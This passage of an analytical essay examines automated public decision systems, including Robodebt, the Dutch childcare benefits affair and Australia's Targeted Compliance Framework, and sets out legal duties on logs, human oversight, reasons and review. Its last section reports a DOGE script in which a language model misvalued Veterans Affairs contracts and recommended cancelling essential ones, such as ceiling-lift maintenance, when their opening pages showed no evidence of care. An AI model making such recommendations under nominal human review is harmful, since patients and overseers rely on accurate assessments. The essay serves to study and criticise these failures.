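Once the agency has found a fault, it can search its records for everyone affected instead of waiting for them to appeal. Suppose one fault caused 400 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, and 12 of the 30 successful appellants were among those 400. If the agency reopens all 400 cases, then together with the other 18 successful appeals, 418 errors are corrected. The share of errors corrected rises from 3% to about 42%.

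Appeals will still miss some faults. If each wrongly refused person has a 3% chance of appealing and winning, a fault that causes 50 wrongful refusals has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of producing no successful appeal. The chance is higher if the fault mainly affects people who rarely appeal.

A random sample doesn't have that bias. In the base case, auditors would have to check about 300 random decisions to find 30 wrong refusals, the same number found in the 100 appeals. Appeals therefore turn up errors with fewer reviews, but only the random sample shows how common errors are. Auditors can combine the two by sampling refusals that nobody appealed. In Medicare Advantage, they could review 400 of these and estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points. That would narrow the range, currently 9% to 98%, to about 9 points.

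### Appeals over a fixed resource

Medicare Advantage insurers can't refuse a remedy on the grounds that it would harm another patient, because approving one patient's nursing care doesn't take away another's. When the number of care packages is fixed, giving one to a successful appellant can mean taking it from someone else. Suppose C received a package with a score of 71, and ten applicants who scored 69 each prove an error worth four points. All ten should have ranked above C, but C has only one package, and a reviewer who hears the appeals one at a time could promise it to all of them. The agency has to correct all the files and rank everyone again, and nine of the ten will still get no package. Before it does so, it should also hear from C, whose file may contain an error too.

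An agency can reduce displacement by holding back a few packages until the appeal period ends. If it has 100 packages and expects about three successful appeals, it can hand out 97 immediately and the rest later. Some people wait a few weeks longer, but nobody loses care that has already started. This works only when there are few errors. A fault that wrongly excluded 40 people would exhaust the reserve, and the agency would have to find more money or redo the ranking.

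An agency can't keep a donor kidney in reserve, and no appeal can return one that surgeons have already transplanted. Reviewers can only improve the patient's place in line for another kidney, as American hospitals did when they credited Black candidates with lost waiting time.

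## Suspending a system and repairing its past decisions

Appeals correct one decision at a time, so they can't keep up with software that repeats a fault every day. By late 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 debt notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. At that pace, a month's delay in suspending the system adds over 80,000 notices to find and review later.

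Stopping also has a cost, because it holds up correct decisions along with the wrong ones. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, h the harm that a wrong decision does, and k the cost of holding up a right one. Suspension is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × k.

Suppose software cancels people's benefits, and wrongly leaving someone without money is five times as bad as paying someone else for four weeks too long. The agency should then stop the software once the chance that a cancellation is wrong passes one sixth, or about 17%. The same threshold applies to the chance that every decision is unlawful, so the agency shouldn't wait until its lawyers are certain. But if the software grants benefits, stopping it leaves eligible people unpaid, so the threshold is much higher unless the agency has another way to pay them.

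### Who can stop a system

The head of an agency can usually suspend a system fastest, since they control the software and need few permissions. They may also have approved the system and be reluctant to admit that it is faulty. A minister can overrule them, but a minister who has promised savings from the system also has a reason not to admit the fault.

A court can bind both, but only if a claimant has a live dispute, and the government may be able to end the dispute by giving that claimant what they want. A legislature can repeal the scheme or cut off its funding. Legislating is slow, and a bill can stall, as the one to restore overrides in Australian home care did.

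Auditors and ombudsmen often find the fault in a system, but they can usually only recommend a halt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but its recommendation doesn't mention a power to stop them. It seems worth giving such a body the power to order a short pause, perhaps of 28 days, which a court could lift early if the auditors had overreacted.

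### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report.

The software compared yearly income in tax records with what people had reported each fortnight. If it had no better information, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, the same mistake Michigan made with quarterly wages. Someone who had worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the rest could appear to owe money. They had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

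Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review decisions on their merits, reached the same conclusion in individual cases. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging, so people could win their appeals while the software sent the same kind of debt to others.

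Those decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish them. An appeal to the second tier would have made them public, but the government never appealed (University of Sydney, 2023). In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

The government dealt with the first court challenge in much the same way. A woman named Masterson sued in February 2019, and the government wiped her debt that May, just before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also wiped the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but her case survived only because the government would not pay interest on the money it had already taken from her. In November 2019 the government accepted that averaging alone could not establish her debt, and around the same time it stopped relying on averaging alone.

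The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and says that the scheme ended in 2020 after the Federal Court found it unlawful. BTW Media describes the court's part more carefully, saying that the government consented to orders in Amato's case and that the whole scheme never went to a contested trial. Robodebt might have lasted longer if a claimant in Amato's position had accepted a slightly better offer.

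Repayment has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In a November 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay $751 million plus $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* values the 2020 settlement at more than $1.8 billion, presumably including debts the government cancelled before people had paid them.

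After the Royal Commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million for the harm. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Running the settlement may cost up to $60 million, about an eighth of the compensation.

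### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The algorithm was only part of the Dutch childcare allowance scandal. From 2013 the Dutch benefits office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the office had unlawfully used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as a factor, so the model's role in selecting applications for checks was discriminatory.

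What happened to those families afterwards depended on the law and on officials. The office interpreted the law as requiring parents to return the whole allowance if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. A parent who had received €10,000 could owe all of it if receipts for €300 were missing. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Separately, when a fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it would stop the allowances of all the agency's clients at once, without evidence against each parent.

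Switching off the model in 2015 would have changed which parents were investigated, but the office could still have demanded everything back from them. It needed to suspend the group stops and debt recovery, neither of which was software. An agency that stops only the algorithm may leave most of the harm in place.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. A legal adviser at the benefits office had urged compensation in an internal memo that March, but managers did not act on it. Ministers admitted serious mistakes in 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

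It had by then promised each affected parent a flat €30,000, meant to spare people a long calculation. Nearly 70,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the flat sum. The flat payment was quick only for parents who accepted it as enough, and some of these families had lost their homes.

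### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's rules for unemployed people produced a much smaller but unusually well-documented failure. People on benefits have to attend appointments and apply for jobs, and they collect demerits if they don't. After repeated failures they enter a "penalty zone", where a third further failure meant losing payments for at least four weeks and having to reapply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains what went wrong.

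Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law so that officials could spare someone who had, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse. The official never considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

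The employment department believed the amendment merely supported existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021, Services Australia, which made the penalty decisions, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting about it as "critically important". Within days the department replied that no processes would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the fault because the people doing them shared the department's belief about the amendment.

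Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The final advice arrived in September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the fault led to 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment services. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 came after the outside lawyers' warning.

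The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but was sure it should have acted well before July, once it had the draft advice. Stopping in September seems right. People the department later repaid received about $1,445 each on average, and there were about 36 cancellations a month, so an immediate pause would have cost the government roughly $50,000 a month in benefits. Some people might also have skipped appointments if they had known about a pause, but the department didn't announce the one it eventually made.

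The pause was also incomplete. After it began, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a neighbouring provision, which the department did not pause until 24 September. The problems with that provision may be much larger, since the Ombudsman cites a Guardian report of an analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters threatening cancellations it could no longer make. The guidelines for the outside employment providers that issue demerits did not mention the pause until June.

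That month the department began contacting the people affected. It offered compensation only to people it thought would have kept their payments if an official had properly exercised the discretion. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of $872,964.

This has some logic, because a person who would have lost the payment anyway may be no worse off. But nobody can know what an official would have decided three years earlier, and the Ombudsman found it unfair to make people find old evidence because of the department's error. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about $450,000, possibly less than reviewing their cases.

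The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026, including cancellations under the neighbouring provision. It began inviting more people to claim compensation the same month. The cancellations it stopped in July 2024 are due to resume in early 2027.

### What caused the delays

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Targeted Compliance Framework |
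|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 2015 | By 2014 | April 2022 |
| First clear official warning | 2014, before launch | 2017 | September 2023 |
| Public acknowledgement | November 2019 | 2019 | November 2024 |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019, when the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule | July 2024 |
| Repayment | From 2020, with more from October 2026 | Mostly from 2021, unfinished in 2025 | From mid-2025 |

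The time from warning to halt was about five years for Robodebt, two years in the Netherlands and ten months for the compliance framework.

In all three cases, somebody knew about the problem long before anybody stopped it. Tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but had no power over the scheme, and a legal adviser can only give advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia bring tribunal cases with significant legal implications to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish important first-tier decisions. It also recommended that two agencies either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. Even if that rule had covered the employment department, it wouldn't have helped much with the compliance framework, because the three months would have run out in June 2024, only weeks before the pause.

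Money mattered most in Robodebt, because the government had included the scheme's savings in its budget and would have to find them elsewhere if it admitted that the debts were unlawful. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals for such schemes state whether they need a change in the law and document the assumptions behind their savings. A finance ministry could go further and count no savings until independent reviewers had recalculated a random sample of the debts. The compliance framework can't have had the same problem, at least with these cancellations, since they saved so little.

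Robodebt also had no practical manual process to fall back on. Staff could ask employers for payslips, but not for 20,000 people a week, so giving up averaging meant giving up most of the debts. The compliance framework was easy to stop, because people kept their payments, but hard to restart lawfully. In December 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness. The government set aside $44 million, mostly for these decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). If cancellations return on schedule, it will have taken more than two and a half years to build what the law had required since 2022.

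### What a workable suspension needs

Before a system launches, the agency should name one official who can stop it, and a deputy. When several agencies share a system, as in the compliance framework, staff in all of them need to know who that official is. The official should have to answer a serious warning in writing within, say, ten working days, either by pausing the system or by giving reasons not to. Copying the answer to an ombudsman would make it harder to ignore a warning. The employment department didn't brief the Ombudsman until almost five months after its pause.

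The agency should also decide what will trigger a suspension before anyone has a failure to defend. For example, if it tolerates an error rate of 5%, reviewers could check 100 random decisions a week and pause the system when they find 12 or more errors. At a true error rate of 5%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the true rate jumped to 20%, the reviewers would have a 99% chance of finding enough errors to pause the system in the first week.

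This would not have caught the fault in the compliance framework, because the reviewers would have marked the cancellations as correct. Suspension also needs legal triggers, such as draft advice that decisions are probably unlawful, or two tribunal losses for the same reason. A change in the law should stop the affected automation by default until someone certifies that the code matches the new wording.

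The right manual fallback depends on what the system does. If it cancels benefits or sets debts, the agency can leave people's payments unchanged. If it grants a benefit, the agency can pay provisional amounts and correct them later, as long as it doesn't then demand large sums back from people who did nothing wrong. Scarce goods are harder to handle. If the agency in the home-care example switches off its scoring software with no replacement, three packages sit unused while five people wait. Staff could give the packages to urgent cases first and then by waiting time, a rough rule that a clerk can apply.

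The agency has to test its manual fallback. One office could work without the software for a day each year and count the decisions it makes, which would also keep staff in practice. If staff can handle 40 cases a day and 200 arrive, the agency needs to decide in advance which 40 to handle first. The test should also cover letters, guidance and related rules, or people will keep receiving threatening letters after the system has been suspended.

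To find everyone affected, the agency must be able to search its decisions by date, legal provision and software version. The employment department could list its 985 cancellations because they all relied on one provision, but its files often lacked the facts an official would have needed to exercise the discretion. Michigan's unemployment case records similarly lacked weekly wages. If the records can't show who lost out, the agency should generally pay those who may have, because it failed to keep the evidence.

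Whoever restarts the system should have to show that the fault is fixed. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan made the October restart depend on system testing, better guidance and further safeguards. But he runs the employment department, so he decides whether his own department's repairs are good enough. An independent reviewer could instead recalculate a sample of cases before the restart and a sample of live decisions a month later.

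## What the law requires on records, oversight, reasons and review

An agency can adopt safeguards voluntarily, but the people affected by its decisions can enforce only those the law requires. The law can require an agency that uses an allocation system to keep records, have people oversee the software, give reasons for decisions, and let people seek review.

The European Union has two main laws on the subject. The AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. In the United States, the most important rule is the constitutional guarantee of due process. Federal agencies must also follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum on AI from the White House budget office. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The United Kingdom rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the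 Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Australia still relies mostly on general administrative law, though its government promised a general framework for automated decisions in July 2026.

| | Records | Oversight | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Automatic logs for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Trained people who can override or stop high-risk AI, from December 2027 | The logic of an automated decision, or the role that high-risk AI played in it | Mostly national law, with a GDPR right to contest some automated decisions |
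| United States | Impact assessments and monitoring of high-impact federal AI | Trained staff who can intervene in high-impact federal AI | Notice with reasons before an agency cuts a benefit | A hearing, sometimes before the cut |
| Canada | A published impact assessment and a record of decisions | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels | An explanation, with more detail at higher levels | Information about how to challenge the decision |
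| United Kingdom | General data-protection duties | Human intervention on request | Information about a significant automated decision | A right to contest it, and a tribunal for most cash benefits |
| Australia | General archive and information laws | No general duty | Written reasons on request for many decisions | Merits review where a statute provides it |

### Records and oversight

Under the AI Act, software that evaluates people's eligibility for essential public benefits is high-risk. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes AI that ranks people for limited hours of home care.

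*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current duties. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for benefits systems. Nobody noticed the fault in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework for 17 months, by which time an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the first 11 months of them.

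The Act also leaves unclear what the logs must contain. It sets minimum contents, including some of the input data, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but not for benefits software. An agency could arguably comply without keeping the version of D's file that omitted the fall, and an auditor could not then re-run the decision.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A ban on overriding like the one in Australian home care would be hard to reconcile with these articles, although the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 leave some room for argument.

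Article 26 also requires an agency to stop using a system and inform the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system, and the assessment must cover who could be harmed and how they can complain. The agency sends the result to a regulator, but Article 27 doesn't require the regulator's approval.

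None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits and similar uses, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For systems already in use before that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. An agency could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and run it for almost three years without complying, as long as it made no significant design changes. This seems like a mistake, because it gives agencies a reason to put off redesigning a poor system.

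The duties in Canada's directive are already in force. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible the effects of its decisions are. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Outside experts must review the system from level II upward. This approach is sensible, since issuing a parking permit shouldn't require the same safeguards as refusing someone asylum. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the directive doesn't bind the provinces, which run most home care and social assistance.

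M-25-21 has a similar gap. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, monitor them, train staff and offer appeals, or else stop using them. But each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, so it has the incentive to understate risk that the Dutch auditors noted. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment benefits and Medicaid.

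### What an agency has to explain

Under the GDPR, someone subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the leading case on what this means, a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld much of the answer as a trade secret.

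In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the claimant could understand which of her data it had used and how. Merely handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this duty. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. By that standard, an itemised page with a few counterfactuals would probably be enough for D, but a page of regression equations would not.

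Trade secrets can still limit what the person sees. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in that case. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk. The judgment doesn't allow such a blanket rule, so agencies that buy software from private companies can't promise them complete secrecy.

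Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for people who consider that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that this right matters only where the GDPR provides none. That will mostly be when an official actually makes the decision and uses a score as advice.

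People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments did not postpone it, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency asked for an explanation today could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk yet.

### American hearings and the *Mathews* test

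American courts developed their rules on benefit cuts long before agencies used scores. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop a family's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The family had to receive notice with reasons and a chance to confront the evidence, and an impartial person had to decide the case on that evidence. When an agency bases its decision on a points table, the right to confront the evidence is of little use unless claimants can see the table and the answers that went into it.

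Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that people on disability insurance had no right to a full hearing before their payments stopped, because those benefits did not depend on financial need and most of the evidence was in medical records. To reach this result it used a test with three parts, which courts still apply:

1. How important is the person's interest?
2. How likely is a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much would an additional safeguard help?
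3. What would the safeguard cost the government, in money and administrative work?

The second part requires an error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* had the same problem with overturn rates that arises in Medicare Advantage. The overturn rate was 58.6% or 3.3%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court gave little weight to either figure.

Suppose a state's software cuts 1,000 people from 56 hours of home care a week to 32, and 100 of the cuts are wrong. Under the first part of the test, these people have a strong interest because they may need the missing 24 hours to wash, eat or get out of bed. They also have low incomes, like the family in *Goldberg*. Someone whose cut is wrong loses 312 hours of care during a 13-week appeal, worth $6,240 at $20 an hour.

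Two safeguards illustrate the second and third parts. The state could send everyone an itemised score before the cut, at $20 each. If this let 40 of the 100 correct the mistake in time, it would save $249,600 worth of care for $20,000, so a court should require it. A second assessor could also visit everyone, at $400 each. If the visits caught another 30 errors, they would save $187,200 worth of care for $400,000. But the price of an hour of care leaves out the bedsores and hospital stays that someone may suffer without it. Courts don't usually put figures on these things, and two judges could easily disagree about the visits.

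The government's best argument is the cost of continuing care for the other 900 people. If all of them appealed and kept their old hours for 13 weeks, the state would pay about $5.6 million for care that its rules no longer allowed, though far fewer would appeal in practice. Federal Medicaid rules largely settle the question in the claimant's favour, because people who ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keep their care until the decision. However, the state can refuse a hearing when the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects everyone in a group.

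Due process also protects only people with a legal claim to the benefit. Someone who already receives it under fixed criteria usually has such a claim, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether an applicant does. So if C received a scarce package because a fall was missing from D's record, C might be entitled to a hearing before losing it, while D might not be entitled to one over the error.

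In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities used due process to challenge the formula that the state's software used to calculate their Medicaid budgets. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, revealed that the state had discarded most of the historical records before fitting the formula because the data were so poor. In 2016 a federal court held that the formula arbitrarily deprived people of benefits and ordered the state to repair it and test it regularly. This remedy was much closer to an audit than to an ordinary appeal, and it helped people who had never complained.

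The Arkansas case was narrower. Nurses there used their own judgement to set hours of home care until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the algorithm, and a lower court made the block permanent the next year. The claimants won because the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. The courts did not have to decide whether 32 hours was enough, so Arkansas could still adopt the simpler and reportedly harsher replacement by following the correct procedure.

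### Officials who only click "approve"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder for an agency to avoid this restriction by having an official sign whatever the software recommends.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a low score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court worried that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would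 not have had to. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

Poland's job centres would probably fail this test, since staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. Allegheny's child-protection staff, who declined to investigate a third of the cases marked for mandatory investigation, would have a better defence if European law applied to them. But a low override rate isn't conclusive, so a court should also ask how long officials spent on each file and what records they could open. How the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision is less settled, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but the reasoning about almost automatic refusals seems to fit both situations.

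Even where Article 22 applies, a national law can authorise automated benefit decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. People's protection then depends largely on how good that law is.

The AI Act is harder to avoid by adding a nominal human reviewer. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Commission's examples also classify software as high-risk even when it only recommends an outcome to a case handler.

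The exemption for narrow tasks has a weakness. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits, provided the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But a busy official may read only the summary. If the summary leaves out D's fall, the software has influenced the outcome as much as a faulty score would.

The British Act tries to solve the problem by defining a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Agencies must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Since February 2026, the Act has allowed many solely automated decisions that the old law prohibited, provided that people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they should cover most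 home-care scores.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel the interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Many of the country's statutes avoid this result by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Without such a provision, it may be unclear whether a person has any decision to challenge.

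### Points tables and other rule-based software

The AI Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), this excludes software that automatically follows rules written solely by people. The definition does include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, even though people write their rules too.

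D's points table, which adds five numbers, seems to fall outside the Act, while a program that combines several hundred medical rules might fall inside. Scores calculated by regression are hard to classify because the guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the traditional methods they exclude, but also count supervised learning as AI, which statisticians commonly do with regression. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind which examples are in scope. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act covers, and until it does, agencies have an incentive to describe their software as simple.

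M-25-21 likewise leaves out software that only follows human-written rules. These exclusions are hard to defend for public benefits. Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and the compliance framework all followed fixed rules, so the AI Act's duties probably wouldn't have applied to them, although logs, trained overseers and a duty to suspend would have been useful in each case. The exclusions are easier to defend for software in general, because the AI Act could become unmanageable if it covered every spreadsheet, but that argument is less persuasive for the small number of programs that decide who gets care.

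Other laws don't depend on the technology. The GDPR restricts automated decisions whether a neural network or a points table makes them. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems, and American due process applies to a benefit cut however the state calculated it. In Europe, claimants have the least protection when their score comes from a points table and an official has properly considered their case, because neither Article 86 of the AI Act nor the GDPR's right to an explanation would apply. They would have to rely on national law on giving reasons.

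### A right to reasons without a right to a new decision

Article 86 gives people only a right to an explanation, so someone who learns from it that the agency made a mistake must seek a remedy under other laws. The GDPR goes further for some automated decisions, such as those based on a contract or on consent, by letting the person demand human intervention and contest the result. But most benefit decisions rest on a statute, and the GDPR leaves it to that statute to provide suitable safeguards.

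Suppose that D lives in the European Union and learns from an explanation that the file wrongly records no recent fall. The GDPR gives D the right to have the agency correct the file, and the corrected file would give a score of 73. But that right doesn't by itself oblige the agency to reopen a decision it made with the old file, so D could still be left without a care package.

Whether D gets a new decision depends mostly on ordinary administrative law. A British tribunal hearing a cash benefit appeal can usually replace the agency's decision with its own. Australia's general review tribunal can do the same for many benefits, though the 2026 disability law narrows what it can do about budgets. If a court rules only on lawfulness, the agency could refuse again for a better reason. Canada's directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but it does not create a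 new tribunal to hear the challenge.

The 28-day limit for reviews in Australian home care shows why the timing of explanations also matters. If the time for an appeal runs from the date of the decision and the agency takes a month to explain it, the claimant will understand the mistake too late to appeal. A legislature could fix this at little cost by starting the time limit when the explanation arrives, and by requiring the agency to decide again whenever a corrected fact would have changed the result.

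## Public budgets, grants and contracts

D can appeal on the ground that the file omits a fall, but not on the ground that there should have been money for a fourth care package. Citizens can rarely appeal against a decision to fund three packages and spend the rest of the money on other things. The people who lose from such a choice may not be party to any decision at all. For example, if a veterans' hospital stops paying a firm to maintain its equipment, the patients are not party to the contract between the hospital and the firm.

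Institutions outside the spending agency have to check its decisions. The legislature votes on the budget beforehand, and the audit office examines the spending afterwards. Courts can rule on whether a decision was lawful, and a supplier who loses a tender can challenge the award. In the European Union, a public buyer must usually wait at least ten days between choosing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. In the United States, a prompt protest to the Government Accountability Office normally holds up the contract for up to 100 days. Suppliers have less protection against cancellation. American agencies can usually end a contract for the government's convenience, leaving the supplier to argue about compensation later.

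Errors are also harder to define. If the law leaves the choice to a government, it may prefer battlefield museums to literacy classes, and no auditor can prove that preference wrong. But an auditor can check what a contract costs, what it buys, and whether it meets the criterion the government chose.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, to review all its contracts within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office led by Elon Musk, gave part of the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care. He wrote a script that used a language model to identify "munchable" contracts, meaning those the VA could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the prompts.

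The script used the model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the contract's total value and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable." Both times the model read only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

The model made serious errors in the first step, a seemingly clerical one. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. Those values total about $37 billion, much of it nonexistent. Correct figures were available in a public database, and Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors.

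In the second step, the prompt instructed the model to flag anything that didn't directly support patient care, work that VA staff could do themselves, and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the prompt did not define. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly do the work, although Lavingia acknowledged that the VA had a hiring freeze.

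One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every field "not found" and recommended cancellation because it had no evidence that the contract involved essential care. In effect, the model recommended cancelling a contract unless its opening pages showed its worth, and it seems unlikely that anybody chose that rule deliberately.

The way DOGE revised the prompt probably made such mistakes more common. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Correcting a prompt only for missed contracts tends to make the model flag more useful contracts along with the useless ones. Lavingia could have tested each version on a few hundred contracts that hospital staff had already classified and counted both kinds of mistake.

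Lavingia said that the VA ended no contract "without human review", and that he only gave its employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. But VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* also reports that in an earlier round, before Lavingia joined, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters. Those limits don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the AI's list, but they are a reason for concern.

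Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed (ProPublica). The count doesn't show how many cancellations AI caused, because the VA was cancelling contracts before the script existed. The VA did cancel at least one contract that the model had flagged, which was for maintaining a gene sequencer (ProPublica), but an official might have had another reason for cancelling it.

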